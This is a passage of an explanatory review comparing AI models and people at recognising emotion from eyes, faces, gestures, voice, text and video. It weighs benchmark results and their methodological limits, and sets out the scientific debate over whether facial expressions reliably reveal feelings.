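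Voting removes errors that differ from one voter to the next. Suppose 40% of people choose the right word for a photograph and 20% choose each of the three wrong ones. Most people are wrong, but the right word would still get the most votes in about 98% of groups of 90, because the wrong votes are split three ways.

Repeated runs of one model don't split this way, because they all use the same weights. A photograph that misleads GPT-4o once will probably mislead it again, towards the same wrong word. If it picks one wrong word in 80% of its runs, a single run still has some chance of being right, but the most common answer across 90 runs will almost certainly be that wrong word. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2026), a separate study using both versions of the test, found that the model's errors were highly consistent from trial to trial.

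Mixed groups, with roughly one run of GPT-4o for every nine people, did slightly better than people alone, at 99.9% and 97.1%. Combining different models might help more than repeating one, but different models may share many of their errors, because six language models agreed closely on which items they got right in a set of written tests described below.

The human groups' near-perfect score also suggests that the answer key for the eyes test records perceived emotion. If the most popular word is correct for practically every photograph, a large enough group of people will reproduce the key almost by definition. Someone who correctly sensed what the person in the photograph was feeling, but disagreed with the majority, would lose a mark. Akben and colleagues recommend human groups for clinical diagnosis and security screening, but their experiment did not test groups on such tasks, where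 the right answer is a fact about the person and may differ from what most onlookers think.

A model that agrees with people may also share their prejudices. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o judged which of two faces belonged to the more competent person. It picked the face favoured by human stereotypes in 88% of 600 trials, where chance is 50%. For trustworthiness, it did so in 73% of trials. Faces are poor evidence of either trait, yet these answers would have scored highly on a test marked by majority opinion.

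### Posed faces

Whole faces give a model more information than eyes alone. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* used NimStim, a set of 672 photographs in which 43 actors pose as happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised, disgusted, calm or neutral. Three models labelled every photograph. GPT-4o scored 86%. EMHIC Global's summary gives 84% for Gemini 2.0 Experimental (kappa 0.81) and 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (kappa 0.70). The study later appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025, according to the news aggregator Mediformatica.

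GPT-4o and Gemini performed about as well as human judges overall. Both were better than people at recognizing surprise, and GPT-4o was also better at recognizing calm and neutral faces. The two-point difference between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance, but Claude scored lower by a margin too large for chance to explain.

Fear was the hardest expression to recognize. The models mistook it for surprise in 36% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. Human raters in *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* also saw surprise in many fearful faces, both in standard posed photographs and in less controlled ones. They called far more faces neutral in the less controlled photographs than in the posed ones, regardless of the labeled emotion.

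Actors who pose for a research database try to make the emotion obvious, which makes it easier to recognize. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, a 2020 comparison using short clips, found that both people and software recognized posed expressions better than spontaneous ones. Overall, people scored 65.1% and the software 65.4%, where chance was 17%, so machines could match the human average on such clips well before chatbots could process images. Despite the similar averages, the software's scores varied much more from one kind of clip to another, with a standard deviation of 40 points against 26 for people. It recognized some expressions almost always and others almost never.

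Recent systems are similarly uneven. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, published in August 2026, found that the models it tested averaged about 74% on two sets of carefully controlled faces but only 44% and 36% on two harder sets. All the vision-language models were biased towards answering "happy". On the hardest set, three of them almost never identified fear, disgust or anger correctly.

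### Gestures and tone of voice

In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026) tested emotion recognition without showing faces. They used 36 video clips of actors filmed from the neck down, covering 18 emotions, and 42 recordings of actors speaking in 21 emotional tones. The actors in the recordings spoke meaningless sentences, so a listener could judge the emotion only by pitch, rhythm and tone.

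Three Gemini models took the test in February and March 2025, answering a multiple-choice question about each clip 20 times with no memory of earlier answers. The human scores came from studies published in 2016 and 2019, with 1,231 participants for gestures and 427 for voices. The researchers had chosen clips that 40% to 95% of people recognized, to avoid trivially easy or nearly impossible ones.

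| | People | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, all | 77% | 71% | 65% | 60% |
| Gestures, positive emotions | 76% | 85% | 80% | 64% |
| Gestures, negative emotions | 77% | 59% | 51% | 53% |
| Voice, all | 45% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| Voice, positive emotions | 45% | 53% | 57% | 36% |
| Voice, negative emotions | 46% | 44% | 43% | 38% |

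People did equally well on positive and negative emotions. On positive gestures, Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than people and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored roughly the same, but all three models scored 18 to 26 points lower than people on negative gestures.

The two newer models matched people on the voice test and, like them, were wrong more than half the time. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score may be slightly inflated, because the researchers tried two settings for the randomness of the models' answers and, for the voice test, kept the one at which that model scored higher.

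Piterman and colleagues call the pattern a positivity bias and warn that a mental health tool with this bias could overlook distress. The worry is reasonable, but in most of the errors they describe, the models mistook one negative emotion for another, taking sadness and anger for disgust, and fear for shame. The warning fits "hurt" better, because no model ever recognized it from gestures, and their answers included "surprised" and, from the oldest model, "happy". A tool that only needs to flag distress might therefore do better than these scores suggest, but one that has to tell sadness from disgust would not.

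The size of the gap is also uncertain. The significance tests count all 20 answers to each clip as separate evidence. But as with the eyes test, a model that misreads a clip once tends to misread it again, so the comparison is really between 14 positive clips and 20 negative ones. A few unusually hard negative clips could explain much of the difference, although people did not find the negative clips any harder.

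The researchers suspect that the bias comes mainly from training on human feedback, which rewards agreeable answers. They point out that only the two newer models showed the bias on voices. They did not test this explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after such training.

### Emotions described in words

Language models have a much larger lead over people on written tests. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, and the people in the original studies of the tests averaged 56%. The lowest-scoring model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 76%.

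| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | the emotion that a short situation would cause, or the cause of an emotion | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | the two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | the thoughts they would have after an upsetting event at work | 86% | 56% |
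| GECo Management | how they would respond to another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

None of these tests includes a face or a voice. In one STEU item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Choosing the correct answer, relief, requires knowing how people feel about bad bosses, which a model can learn from text such as novels and advice columns.

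The longer stories do mention outward signs, but the writer has already picked them out. In one, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. She chats and laughs with her friends, her heart beats faster when the singer appears, and she closes her eyes and wishes the moment would last forever. The reader learns all of this from the text. Someone watching her in the crowd would have to notice that her eyes were closed and work out that she was enjoying herself rather than feeling faint, and could not see her heart rate or her wish.

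The 25-point lead should also be discounted somewhat, because the two GECo tests ask people what they themselves would think or do. A person who tends to brood over criticism may say so and lose marks, whereas a language model can give the textbook answer. On GECo Regulation, test-takers pick two of four thoughts and get half a mark if one of the two is healthy, so random picking would score 50% on average. The human score of 56% is barely above that and probably reflects people's habits more than their knowledge.

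Later in the same study, Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 British and American adults. These adults averaged 62%, six points more than the earlier groups, many of whom were students. The comparison is probably fairest on the two tests of understanding, STEU and GEMOK-Blends, where the models still led the original samples by a large margin, 18 points on each. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports similar STEU scores for other models: 80% for GPT-4o, 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 71% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

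To measure directly how much harder it is for a model to see an emotion than to infer it from a description, researchers need to present the same scenes in both forms. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave versions of GPT-4 and Claude social interactions as pictures, dialogue or both. With both, the models performed broadly like people. Adding the pictures to the dialogue somewhat limited their recognition of basic emotions, helped them recognize compound ones, and made no significant difference to their reasoning about emotions. For basic emotions at least, the dialogue seems to have been more useful to the models than the pictures.

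### Choosing from a list

Every test so far offers a list of possible answers, which makes the task easier than it is outside the laboratory. Test-takers can rule out the words that clearly don't fit and guess among the rest, even if they couldn't name the emotion unaided. They also don't need to notice that an emotion is present, since the question implies it.

Forced choice gives people and models the same list of words to choose from, which inflates both scores as estimates of everyday ability but does not by itself explain why a model beats people. The list may still help models more. The right word might tend to be more specific than the wrong ones, for instance, and language models are very good at picking up such patterns. Running the eyes test without the photographs would show how often a model can pick the right word from the list alone.

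Scoring each question separately can also make a model's understanding look more reliable than it is. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a written test of what characters in a story know and believe, which asks several differently worded questions about each scenario. Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers every question correctly. The best score in 2023 was 12.3, by GPT-4. Four leading models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored above 60, while people scored 87.5. Nobody seems to have scored an emotion test this way, but some of the models' correct answers on the eyes test could depend just as much on how the question is worded.

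### Answers in the training data

A model's training data may also have included the test questions. The eyes test has circulated widely for more than twenty years, often with its answers, and Akben and colleagues think it likely that GPT-4o was trained on it. They consider this unlikely for the multiracial version, which is newer and had limited distribution. If memorization explained GPT-4o's lead, the lead should be smaller on the newer test, but it was 19 points on the original and 21 on the multiracial version.

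The written tests allow a similar check for memorized answers. The full item lists of STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are available online, but the items of GECo Regulation are under copyright, so Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries. The models scored 86% on GECo Regulation, at least as high as on the three public tests. Neither comparison is conclusive, because copyrighted items may still have been in the training data and the tests differ in difficulty, but both suggest that memorized answers account for little of the result.

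Models may have trained on the classic tests, and the surest way around this is to use new material. Partly for this reason, researchers built a test from Velázquez's portraits, according to the Spanish university UFV. The paintings are widely available online, but the questions about them are new.

### What the eyes test measures

Even without leaked answers, a high score on the eyes test may not mean that a model reads faces well. The original version uses difficult words for mental states, which puts people who don't know one of the four words at a disadvantage, while a language model doesn't have this problem. However, vocabulary alone cannot explain GPT-4o's lead, which was just as large on the multiracial version, where the words are easier.

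The photographs are also still, tightly cropped and chosen to have one best answer. Akben and colleagues say that GPT-4o's advantage reflects the limits of such tests as much as it reflects the model. They add that the most skilled people score so close to the maximum that the test cannot measure any finer abilities they may have. These people and GPT-4o could differ widely in how well they read emotion in ordinary conversation and still get nearly the same score.

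*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* reports that the model did better than people when the photographs were upright but worse when they were upside down. Its pattern of mistakes resembled the human pattern on upright faces but differed from it on inverted ones. GPT-4o evidently depends more than people do on faces being upright. This could come from learning mostly from upright faces or, less probably given the results on the newer test, from having memorized the familiar pictures.

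### Newer models

The models in these comparisons are old by the standards of late 2026. Two of the studies came out in August and September 2026, yet one tested GPT-4o and the other Gemini models from early 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat of the eyes test or the gesture test with a current model. AIMultiple's test of 2026 models has no human scores, so it cannot show whether these models are now ahead of people or behind them.

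Results from a related task suggest that the gesture results in particular may be out of date. In *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, Gemini models assessed behaviour in home videos, and these assessments were used to predict autism. Accuracy rose from 72.0% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 89.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about 15 months later. Piterman and colleagues tested models from the 1.5 and 2.0 generations, which scored between 72% and 80% on the autism task. However, rating a child's behaviour is different from naming an actor's emotion, and models could improve at understanding video in general but remain weak at recognising negative emotions. Researchers with access to a current model could test it on the gesture and voice recordings, which the developers supply on request.

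## Video, voice and context

A photograph in a test usually shows one face with one expression. A person in a real scene moves, talks, listens and reacts to things that happened before anyone started filming. A recording of the scene gives a machine more evidence than a photograph does, but the evidence is spread over time and often conflicts.

Timing can change what an expression means. A smile that spreads slowly after good news differs from one that vanishes as soon as the other person turns away, though a single frame of each could look identical. People also blend expressions, as when they laugh and cry at a wedding, and suppress them, as when an angry employee shows the boss only a tight jaw.

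Some of the context needed to interpret a person's emotions is not in the recording. *Emotional capabilities evaluation of multimodal large language model in dynamic social interaction* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a 48-second restaurant scene from the film *From Beijing with Love*. The woman appears to be cooperating with the man across the table, but she has secret orders to kill him. Someone who has seen the rest of the film will read her very differently from someone who has seen only the clip.

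### A sarcastic compliment

Suppose Ben goes out for milk and comes back two hours later. His flatmate Ana gives a small smile and says, "That was quick." Her words suggest pleased surprise, and her smile weakly suggests friendliness. Her voice is flat and she drags out the last word, which suggests boredom or annoyance. The two-hour wait makes her words false, so she is almost certainly being sarcastic. It is harder to tell whether she is annoyed or only teasing.

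A system has to combine these channels somehow, and Shou and colleagues describe how the methods developed. In late fusion, a separate program judges each channel and the system averages the answers. Suppose the programs for words, face and voice give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that Ana is pleased:

(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.6

The system classifies her as pleased. Giving the voice more weight would fix this case but cause errors with people who always speak flatly. The real clue is the mismatch between her enthusiastic words and her flat voice. Averaging loses that information, because three channels that each gave 0.6 would produce the same result.

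Early fusion joins the numbers that describe each channel into one long list, and a single classifier assigns an emotion to it. With enough training examples, the classifier can learn that praise in a flat voice often means sarcasm. Shou and colleagues report that in practice these simple methods captured little of the interaction between channels and overfitted, learning the peculiarities of their training data.

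Newer systems use cross-modal attention, which computes how relevant each moment in one channel is to a given moment in another:

α_j = exp(q · k_j) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i)

Here q is a vector for a word such as "quick", and k_j is a vector for one slice of the sound. Their product is large if the network has learned that the two belong together. Suppose there are only two slices, the drawn-out vowel with a product of 2 and the pause before it with a product of 0. The vowel then gets a weight of e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, and the pause gets 0.12. The system's stored information about the word now includes how Ana said it. The channels do not have to line up exactly, which helps because a smile may come a moment after the word it belongs to.

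However, the system has to get the two-hour wait from earlier footage, the preceding conversation or a note in the prompt, because no method of fusion can supply it.

### Scores on short clips

*MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the largest test of this kind. It tested 20 models on 6,500 clips from older datasets, with a list of possible labels for each clip. In three of the eight tasks, the models identify the emotion in laboratory, uncontrolled and noisy recordings. Two others use finer categories or allow several emotions at once. In another two, the models judge how positive or negative the clip is, on a coarse or a fine scale, and in the last they identify what the speaker intends.

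When the emotion changed during a longer video, the researchers cut it into pieces with one consistent label each. The benchmark therefore tests models on video and sound but hardly tests whether they can follow an emotion as it changes.

Each model receives three scores. A language model, GPT-4.1, first splits each answer into steps, the last of which is the model's choice of label. The recognition score is the share of clips for which that choice is right. If a clip has several correct labels, its score is the share of them that the model named, so extra wrong labels don't lower the score. For the reasoning score, GPT-4o uses frames from the video, a written description of the sound and the correct label to mark each of the other steps right or wrong. The combined score is the average of the recognition and reasoning scores.

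| Model | Input besides text | Recognition | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | pictures | 39.3% | 72.7% | 56.0% |
| Audio-Reasoner | sound | 38.1% | 71.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | pictures | 27.8% | 79.8% | 53.8% |
| AffectGPT | pictures and sound | 11.9% | 50.6% | 31.2% |
| HumanOmni | pictures and sound | 36.0% | 0.3% | 18.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recognition score and the highest combined score, but the combined score is a poor guide to how well a model recognizes emotion. HumanOmni chose the right label almost as often as Gemini, but it answered in a word or two, so it scored almost nothing for reasoning. GPT-4o got the highest reasoning score, but the judge was also GPT-4o. Five human experts checked the judge on 373 steps and agreed with it closely (kappa 0.86), but that check pooled answers from different models and would not reveal a modest preference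 for GPT-4o's own answers.

The experts marked the machines' reasoning and did not take the test themselves, so there is no human score to set beside the 39.3%.

Gemini received only the pictures, and Audio-Reasoner, a model with 7 billion parameters, received only the sound. Their scores were almost the same. None of the seven models that received both beat either of them, but all seven are small, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of a second channel. It does suggest that the best score underestimates what Gemini could do with the whole clip. In one example, Gemini missed a character's fear that was clear from the sound.

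Later scores on this benchmark may not be comparable with these. *MER-R1* (2026), which introduces a newer emotion model, used a Gemini model to judge every system it compared, because the original GPT-4o judge was no longer available.

### People and models in conversation

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did give people the test in *EmoBench-M*. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 clips in 13 scenarios, and the scenarios fall into three groups. The basic recognition group covers acted speech and song, and videos of people giving opinions. The conversation group includes clips from the television series *Friends* and several Chinese collections. The social group covers humour, sarcasm and explaining why an audience laughed.

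| | People | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recognition | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| Conversation | 84.4 | 53.4 |
| Humour, sarcasm and laughter | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| Average | 73.0 | 62.3 |

Nearly the whole gap comes from conversation. One conversation scenario is unusually hard because the model has to choose both an emotion and an intention, and Gemini scored only 11.1% on it. But that scenario alone cannot explain the gap. Even if people had scored 100% on it, they would still have averaged 80.5% on the other four conversation scenarios, where Gemini averaged 63.9%. This assumes that Hu and colleagues averaged the human scores the same way as the model's.

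The size of the gap may also depend on who took the test. Hu and colleagues attribute the fairly low human score on humour and sarcasm to cultural differences between the participants and the material. At least three of the five conversation scenarios use Chinese recordings, so participants familiar with the language and culture would have had an advantage in those scenarios.

The models had difficulty recognising sarcasm. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly judged whether a remark was sarcastic 64.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and no other model did better. On humour, also a yes-or-no question, it scored 79.2%. The questions often quote the speaker's words, so a model can answer some of them correctly from the text alone. In one item, the speaker asks whether there is a new girlfriend in there, "Cause you might need one", which seems sarcastic even without hearing it. Ana's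 remark would be harder because her words are an ordinary compliment.

Models newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash may well have narrowed the gap. The test also leaves out the back-and-forth of real conversation, in which Ben could ask Ana whether she is cross. As *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) points out, a model answers once per prompt and never has to adapt to a reply.

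### Emotion shown and emotion evoked

A clip of a crying baby can make viewers feel tender, though the baby shows no tenderness. A model that describes the mood of a scene may therefore be reporting what viewers would feel rather than what anyone in it expresses. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately, with 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos.

The researchers used face-detection software to put clips with clearly visible faces in the part on expressed emotion and the rest in the part on evoked emotion. For 400 clips, 15 volunteers watched the whole video with sound, chose emotion words from a list of 130 or added their own, and rated valence, arousal and dominance (how much control the person seems to have or the viewer feels). The researchers kept the 383 clips on which the ratings agreed well enough.

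For the other 2,141 clips, models drafted the emotion words. One model described the pictures and another the sound. GPT-5.4 identified conflicts between the descriptions, had both models re-examine the clip and then merged the results. People checked every label. In one clip, a newborn cries faintly in a softly lit hospital room. The pictures suggested calm and the sound suggested concern, and the merged answer included tenderness, serenity and concern. About 30% of these clips are hard cases like this, with conflicting channels or mixed emotions.

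Some questions ask for a yes or no or offer a list of answers. Random guessing would score about 40% overall.

| | Expressed emotion | Evoked emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Best model overall | 62.4% (Qwen3.5-VL-9B) | 60.1% (Qwen3-Omni) |
| GPT-5.4, questions about one video | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| Best model, comparing two videos | 54.9% (InternVL3-8B) | 54.4% (Qwen3-Omni) |

Models did slightly better on expressed emotion than on evoked emotion here. The order reversed when they had to supply their own emotion words: GPT-5.4 scored 61.5% for evoked emotion and 53.3% for expressed emotion. Both scores include partial credit for near misses, so they are not accuracies. For example, answering "surprise" when the correct answer is joy loses fewer points than answering "anger". The scoring also penalizes a model for naming too many or too few emotions.

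GPT-5.4 scored highest on both parts of this task, but this is less impressive because it had helped draft most of the labels, and human checkers may have kept its wording wherever it seemed acceptable. However, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the video without sound, which probably lowered their scores. The results tables include a baseline for guessing but no human scores.

Because each video belongs to only one part, the parts differ in their clips as well as their questions, and either could explain a difference of a few points. The design also never tests a model on both what a person expresses and how a viewer would react to the same scene, so a model that confuses the two could still do well.

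### Pictures, words or both

In their film study, Zhou and colleagues kept the scenes the same and changed only the input. They chose one conversation from each of 15 Chinese films, 149 utterances in all, and compared how much weight people and GPT-4 with vision gave to each of 16 emotions.

With images only, the model's average differed reliably from the human average for ten of the 16 emotions. It differed for six with words only and for seven with both, so adding images to words did not bring the model closer to people by this measure.

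But images and words helped with different emotions. People gave anger 11% of the total weight. The model gave it 4% from images and 8% from words, perhaps because the actors' anger was clearer in what they said than in how they looked. People gave concentration 12%. The model gave it 17% from images, 6% from words and 10% from both together, which was close to the human figure. Other errors, such as giving doubt about twice as much weight as people did, appeared in all three conditions.

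These averages can hide mistakes, because a model that assigned anger to all the wrong utterances could still match the human average for anger. The study used one older model and 15 scenes, so it is better evidence that each channel carries different information than of how well machines use that information.

Words alone can also be too little to identify an emotion. In *Quantifying the Affective Gap*, Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to sort 1,000 sentences into 13 emotions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 39.9% right, GPT-5.4 38.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 38.0%, with no reliable difference between them. The models received only written sentences, so the study did not test how well they read faces or voices.

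Obiuwevwi and colleagues suggest that the three models have reached the same limit for zero-shot answers. The cause could be the models, but it could equally be the sentences, since a single line out of context often fits several of the 13 words. The models did worst on love, confusion and shame.

### Very brief expressions

A micro-expression is a facial movement that lasts less than about half a second, often because the person is trying to hide it. Researchers usually record micro-expressions by showing volunteers emotional film clips, asking them to keep a straight face, and filming them with a high-speed camera. CASME II, a widely used collection from 2014, contains 247 micro-expressions from 26 people, filmed at 200 frames per second. An expression that lasts a fifth of a second fills 40 of those frames, but a system that samples one frame per second would miss it four times out of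 five.

The CASME II paper reported an accuracy of 63% with five categories. One category, "others", covered about 40% of the clips, so a program that always chose it would have been right that often. By 2023 the best specialized programs had F1 scores above 0.8 on people they had not been trained on, but with only three categories: positive, negative and surprise.

Scores usually fall when the training and test clips come from different laboratories, because the cameras, the lighting and the way coders assign labels all differ. Tests also usually use clips already cut to the micro-expression. In continuous video, a program must first find the movement among blinks, speech and head turns, which is much harder. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which GPT-4 with vision, a general-purpose model, had trouble with both micro-expressions and changes over time.

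### General and specially trained models

Extra training on emotion improved a small model's scores on still faces, but results on video are mixed. On Gao and colleagues' questions about expressed emotion, the general model Qwen3.5-VL-9B scored 62.4%, ahead of the emotion-trained models Emotion-Qwen (59.1%) and EEmo-Logic (57.2%). EEmo-Logic, trained on the emotions that images evoke, came second on evoked emotion with 58.4%. This suggests that specialized training helps most on material similar to the training data.

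AffectGPT, another specialist, did badly on both benchmarks. On yes-or-no questions comparing two videos, it scored 41% for expressed emotion and 36% for evoked emotion. A model that could not recognize emotions would score about 50% by guessing, so AffectGPT probably often failed to answer in the required form. Its score of 11.9% on MME-Emotion may therefore also understate what it can recognize.

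Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that specialized training can make small models comparable with much larger general ones. HumanOmni's recognition score supports this, as does *OneEmo* (2026), which describes a specialized model that beat other open models on most tasks and came close to larger commercial ones. For basic perception, its developers trained and tested it on separate datasets, so that result is fairly convincing. For understanding and interaction, the training and test examples came from the same datasets, so part of its advantage there could come from having learned how those datasets are labeled.

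### Misreadings and disputed labels

As with still faces, a wrong answer can come from a misreading, overlapping categories or a disputed label. A benchmark score counts all three as the same kind of error, but some of the results above can distinguish them.

Gemini's mistake about the frightened character was a failure of perception, because the evidence was in the sound, which it never received. Qwen2.5-Omni, which did receive sound, failed on a different clip after narrowing the answer down to fear or surprise. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attribute this error to weak vision, since the face showed fear. But fear and surprise look alike, and people often confuse them in photographs too, so the problem may lie partly in the categories.

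Human scores are the most helpful evidence for interpreting a model's errors. On EmoBench-M's basic recognition tasks, people and Gemini 2.0 Flash both got almost 40% of the answers wrong. When people do that badly, a model's errors may come largely from ambiguous clips or doubtful labels. On the conversation tasks, people scored 84%, so most of those labels can be inferred from the clips, and the model's lower score reflects a real weakness. It is still unknown whether that weakness lies in processing tone of voice, gaze or context.

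For EmoBench-M, three graduate students reviewed the clips, and the team removed any whose original label did not win their vote. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the mixed and ambiguous moments that make real conversations hard to read. If one reviewer had thought Ana was annoyed, another amused and the third pleased, her remark would probably have been removed.

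## What faces reveal about what people feel

If a machine detected every facial movement and always chose the same word for an expression as most onlookers, it would read displayed expressions perfectly. Whether it could also identify what people felt depends on how closely facial expressions match feelings, which psychologists have debated for a century.

### Three tests of an expression

In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues describe three tests that an expression must pass before anyone can use it to diagnose an emotion. Reliability is how often the emotion produces the expression. If angry people nearly always scowl, scowling is a reliable expression of anger. Specificity is how far the expression is confined to that emotion. A scowl is not specific to anger if people also scowl when they are sad, confused or have indigestion. Generalizability is whether both patterns hold across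 studies and populations, including infants, people blind from birth and small, remote societies.

To measure reliability, researchers usually film volunteers' faces while trying to evoke an emotion. They might show a short movie clip, or ask the volunteers to imagine that a cousin has just died. They use a questionnaire to check that the volunteers feel roughly the intended emotion, and then count how often the expected facial movements appear.

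In Western studies, people scowl in about 35% of angry episodes, according to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a newer article by Barrett and colleagues. In the other 65% they do something else, anything from a show of silent solidarity to a fist on the table. Scowling is therefore only weakly linked to anger. The 2019 review uses "weak" for correlations of about 0.20 to 0.39 between an emotion and its expression, and even 0.39 accounts for only 15% of the variation. Barrett and colleagues attribute much of the rest to context, meaning anything the experiment did not measure, such as who else was in the room, how the person had slept and what had happened a moment earlier.

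Anger also does badly on specificity, and the published definitions help explain why. The four-unit definition is only one of several that Barrett and colleagues list. When other researchers looked for a core pattern of anger shared by five cultures, they found only two units, lowered brows and tightened eyelids, which also appear when someone squints at a small object.

The evidence on generalizability is patchy. The definitions for adults do not carry over to babies. Of 19 facial patterns that one coding scheme proposed for infants' negative emotions, only three matched the adult versions. There is a larger gap in the evidence from everyday life. The most sensitive instrument uses electrodes on the skin to detect muscle contractions too faint to see. Barrett and colleagues found 123 articles that used it, and none measured natural facial movements outside a laboratory. The 35% figure could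 therefore be too high or too low for a kitchen or an office.

The review adds a further condition, validity. Even if a face passed all three tests, researchers would still have to show that the person making it was really in the expected state, preferably with evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Almost no study attempts this, which weakens the case against reading emotions from faces as well as the case for it. If researchers counted some volunteers as angry who were not, the true rate of scowling in anger is probably higher than 35%.

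### From a scowl back to anger

Getting from the 35% to the probability that a scowling person is angry requires two more numbers: how common anger is and how often people scowl for other reasons. Both vary from place to place, so the values here are only illustrative. Suppose that a person is angry in 10% of moments and scowls in 10% of the moments when they are not. In 1,000 moments:

| | Scowl | No scowl | Total |
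|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Not angry | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 125 scowls come with anger:

p(anger | scowl) = (0.35 × 0.10) / (0.35 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.28

A scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 28%, and the absence of one lowers it to 7%. But if a program reports anger whenever someone scowls, 72% of its reports will be wrong, and it will miss 65 of the 100 angry moments.

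That program detects every scowl. Suppose a less accurate one detects 80% of scowls and also reports a scowl on 5% of the faces that have none. The chance that a person it reports as scowling is angry would then be 22%, so perfect detection would raise that chance by only six percentage points, to 28%.

A perfect reader would use more than scowls. Suppose a vocal clue is also 3.5 times as common in anger as at other times. If the two clues are otherwise unrelated, the probability of anger when both are present is 58%. The actual gain would be smaller because real clues overlap. For example, someone struggling with a screw may both frown and answer curtly without being angry.

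### The case for basic emotion theory

Supporters of basic emotion theory can hold that facial movements have a real, shared link to emotions, despite variation, without claiming that a scowl proves anger. Barrett and colleagues quote two of them, Keltner and Cordaro, who wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between particular muscle movements and every experience of an emotion.

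Much of the evidence that faces reveal feelings comes from studies of how people label expressions. *What's Real?* (Barrett and Theriault, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of about 100 studies in which 22,000 people from 20 countries looked at photographs of posed scowls and labelled them as anger more often than chance would predict. That would be hard to explain if scowls had nothing to do with anger.

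Constructionists answer that most of these studies used the same method, which may have produced much of the agreement. Studies using other methods have found less agreement. Affective Science Lab's *Emotion*, a list of papers from Barrett's laboratory, includes a 2014 study of the Himba, a people in Namibia with little exposure to Western culture. When the experimenter gave them no emotion words, Himba participants sorted photographs of faces into different groups than Americans did. *The relational ground of emotion*, a 2026 critique of the theory, cites a finding that Trobriand Islanders, in Papua New Guinea, took the standard "fear" face for a threat or a sign of aggression.

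These exceptions do not outweigh 100 studies, but the recognition evidence has a more basic limitation because it measures only perceived emotion. It shows that people in many countries associate scowls with anger, which they could have learned from a fairly weak link between the two. With the illustrative figures above, most scowls have a cause other than anger, but people scowl three and a half times as often when angry as when not, which is enough for anyone to notice over a lifetime.

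Natural behaviour is a better test than posed photographs. In a 2021 study in *Nature*, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used machine learning to classify the expressions in 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries. The videos showed events such as weddings and sports (Lindquist, 2022). Each of 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in particular situations, and about 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. This is probably the strongest evidence for the theory, because nobody told the people in the videos which expressions to make.

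But this study didn't ask the people in the videos what they felt, either. It links facial expressions to situations, and a guest who smiles at a wedding may be delighted, bored or aware of the camera. The program had also learned to identify each expression from labels people supplied. With 6 million videos, even a weak tendency is easy to detect, so the result is much stronger evidence that a worldwide pattern exists than that any one smile reliably shows what a person feels.

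Supporters can also object that laboratory studies evoke only weak emotions. A film clip about an injustice provokes less anger than being cheated out of a month's wages, and enraged people may scowl far more than 35% of the time. This objection is fair but largely untested. Barrett and colleagues note that researchers rarely check whether stronger emotions come with stronger facial movements.

Even if it is right, it helps less than one might expect. If people scowled in 70% of angry moments instead of 35%, with the other illustrative figures unchanged, a scowl would indicate anger 44% of the time. Halving the number of scowls with other causes would have the same effect. Looking only at stronger emotions might not reduce those scowls, because pain, physical effort and triumph in a contest also lower the brows and can also be intense.

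The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that studies of faces show a correlation between situations and expressions that is above zero but below one. Expressions are therefore not arbitrary, but they don't follow a fixed code either. Most researchers on either side of the debate could accept this, but they disagree about where the remaining variation comes from.

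### Why machine learning has not settled the dispute

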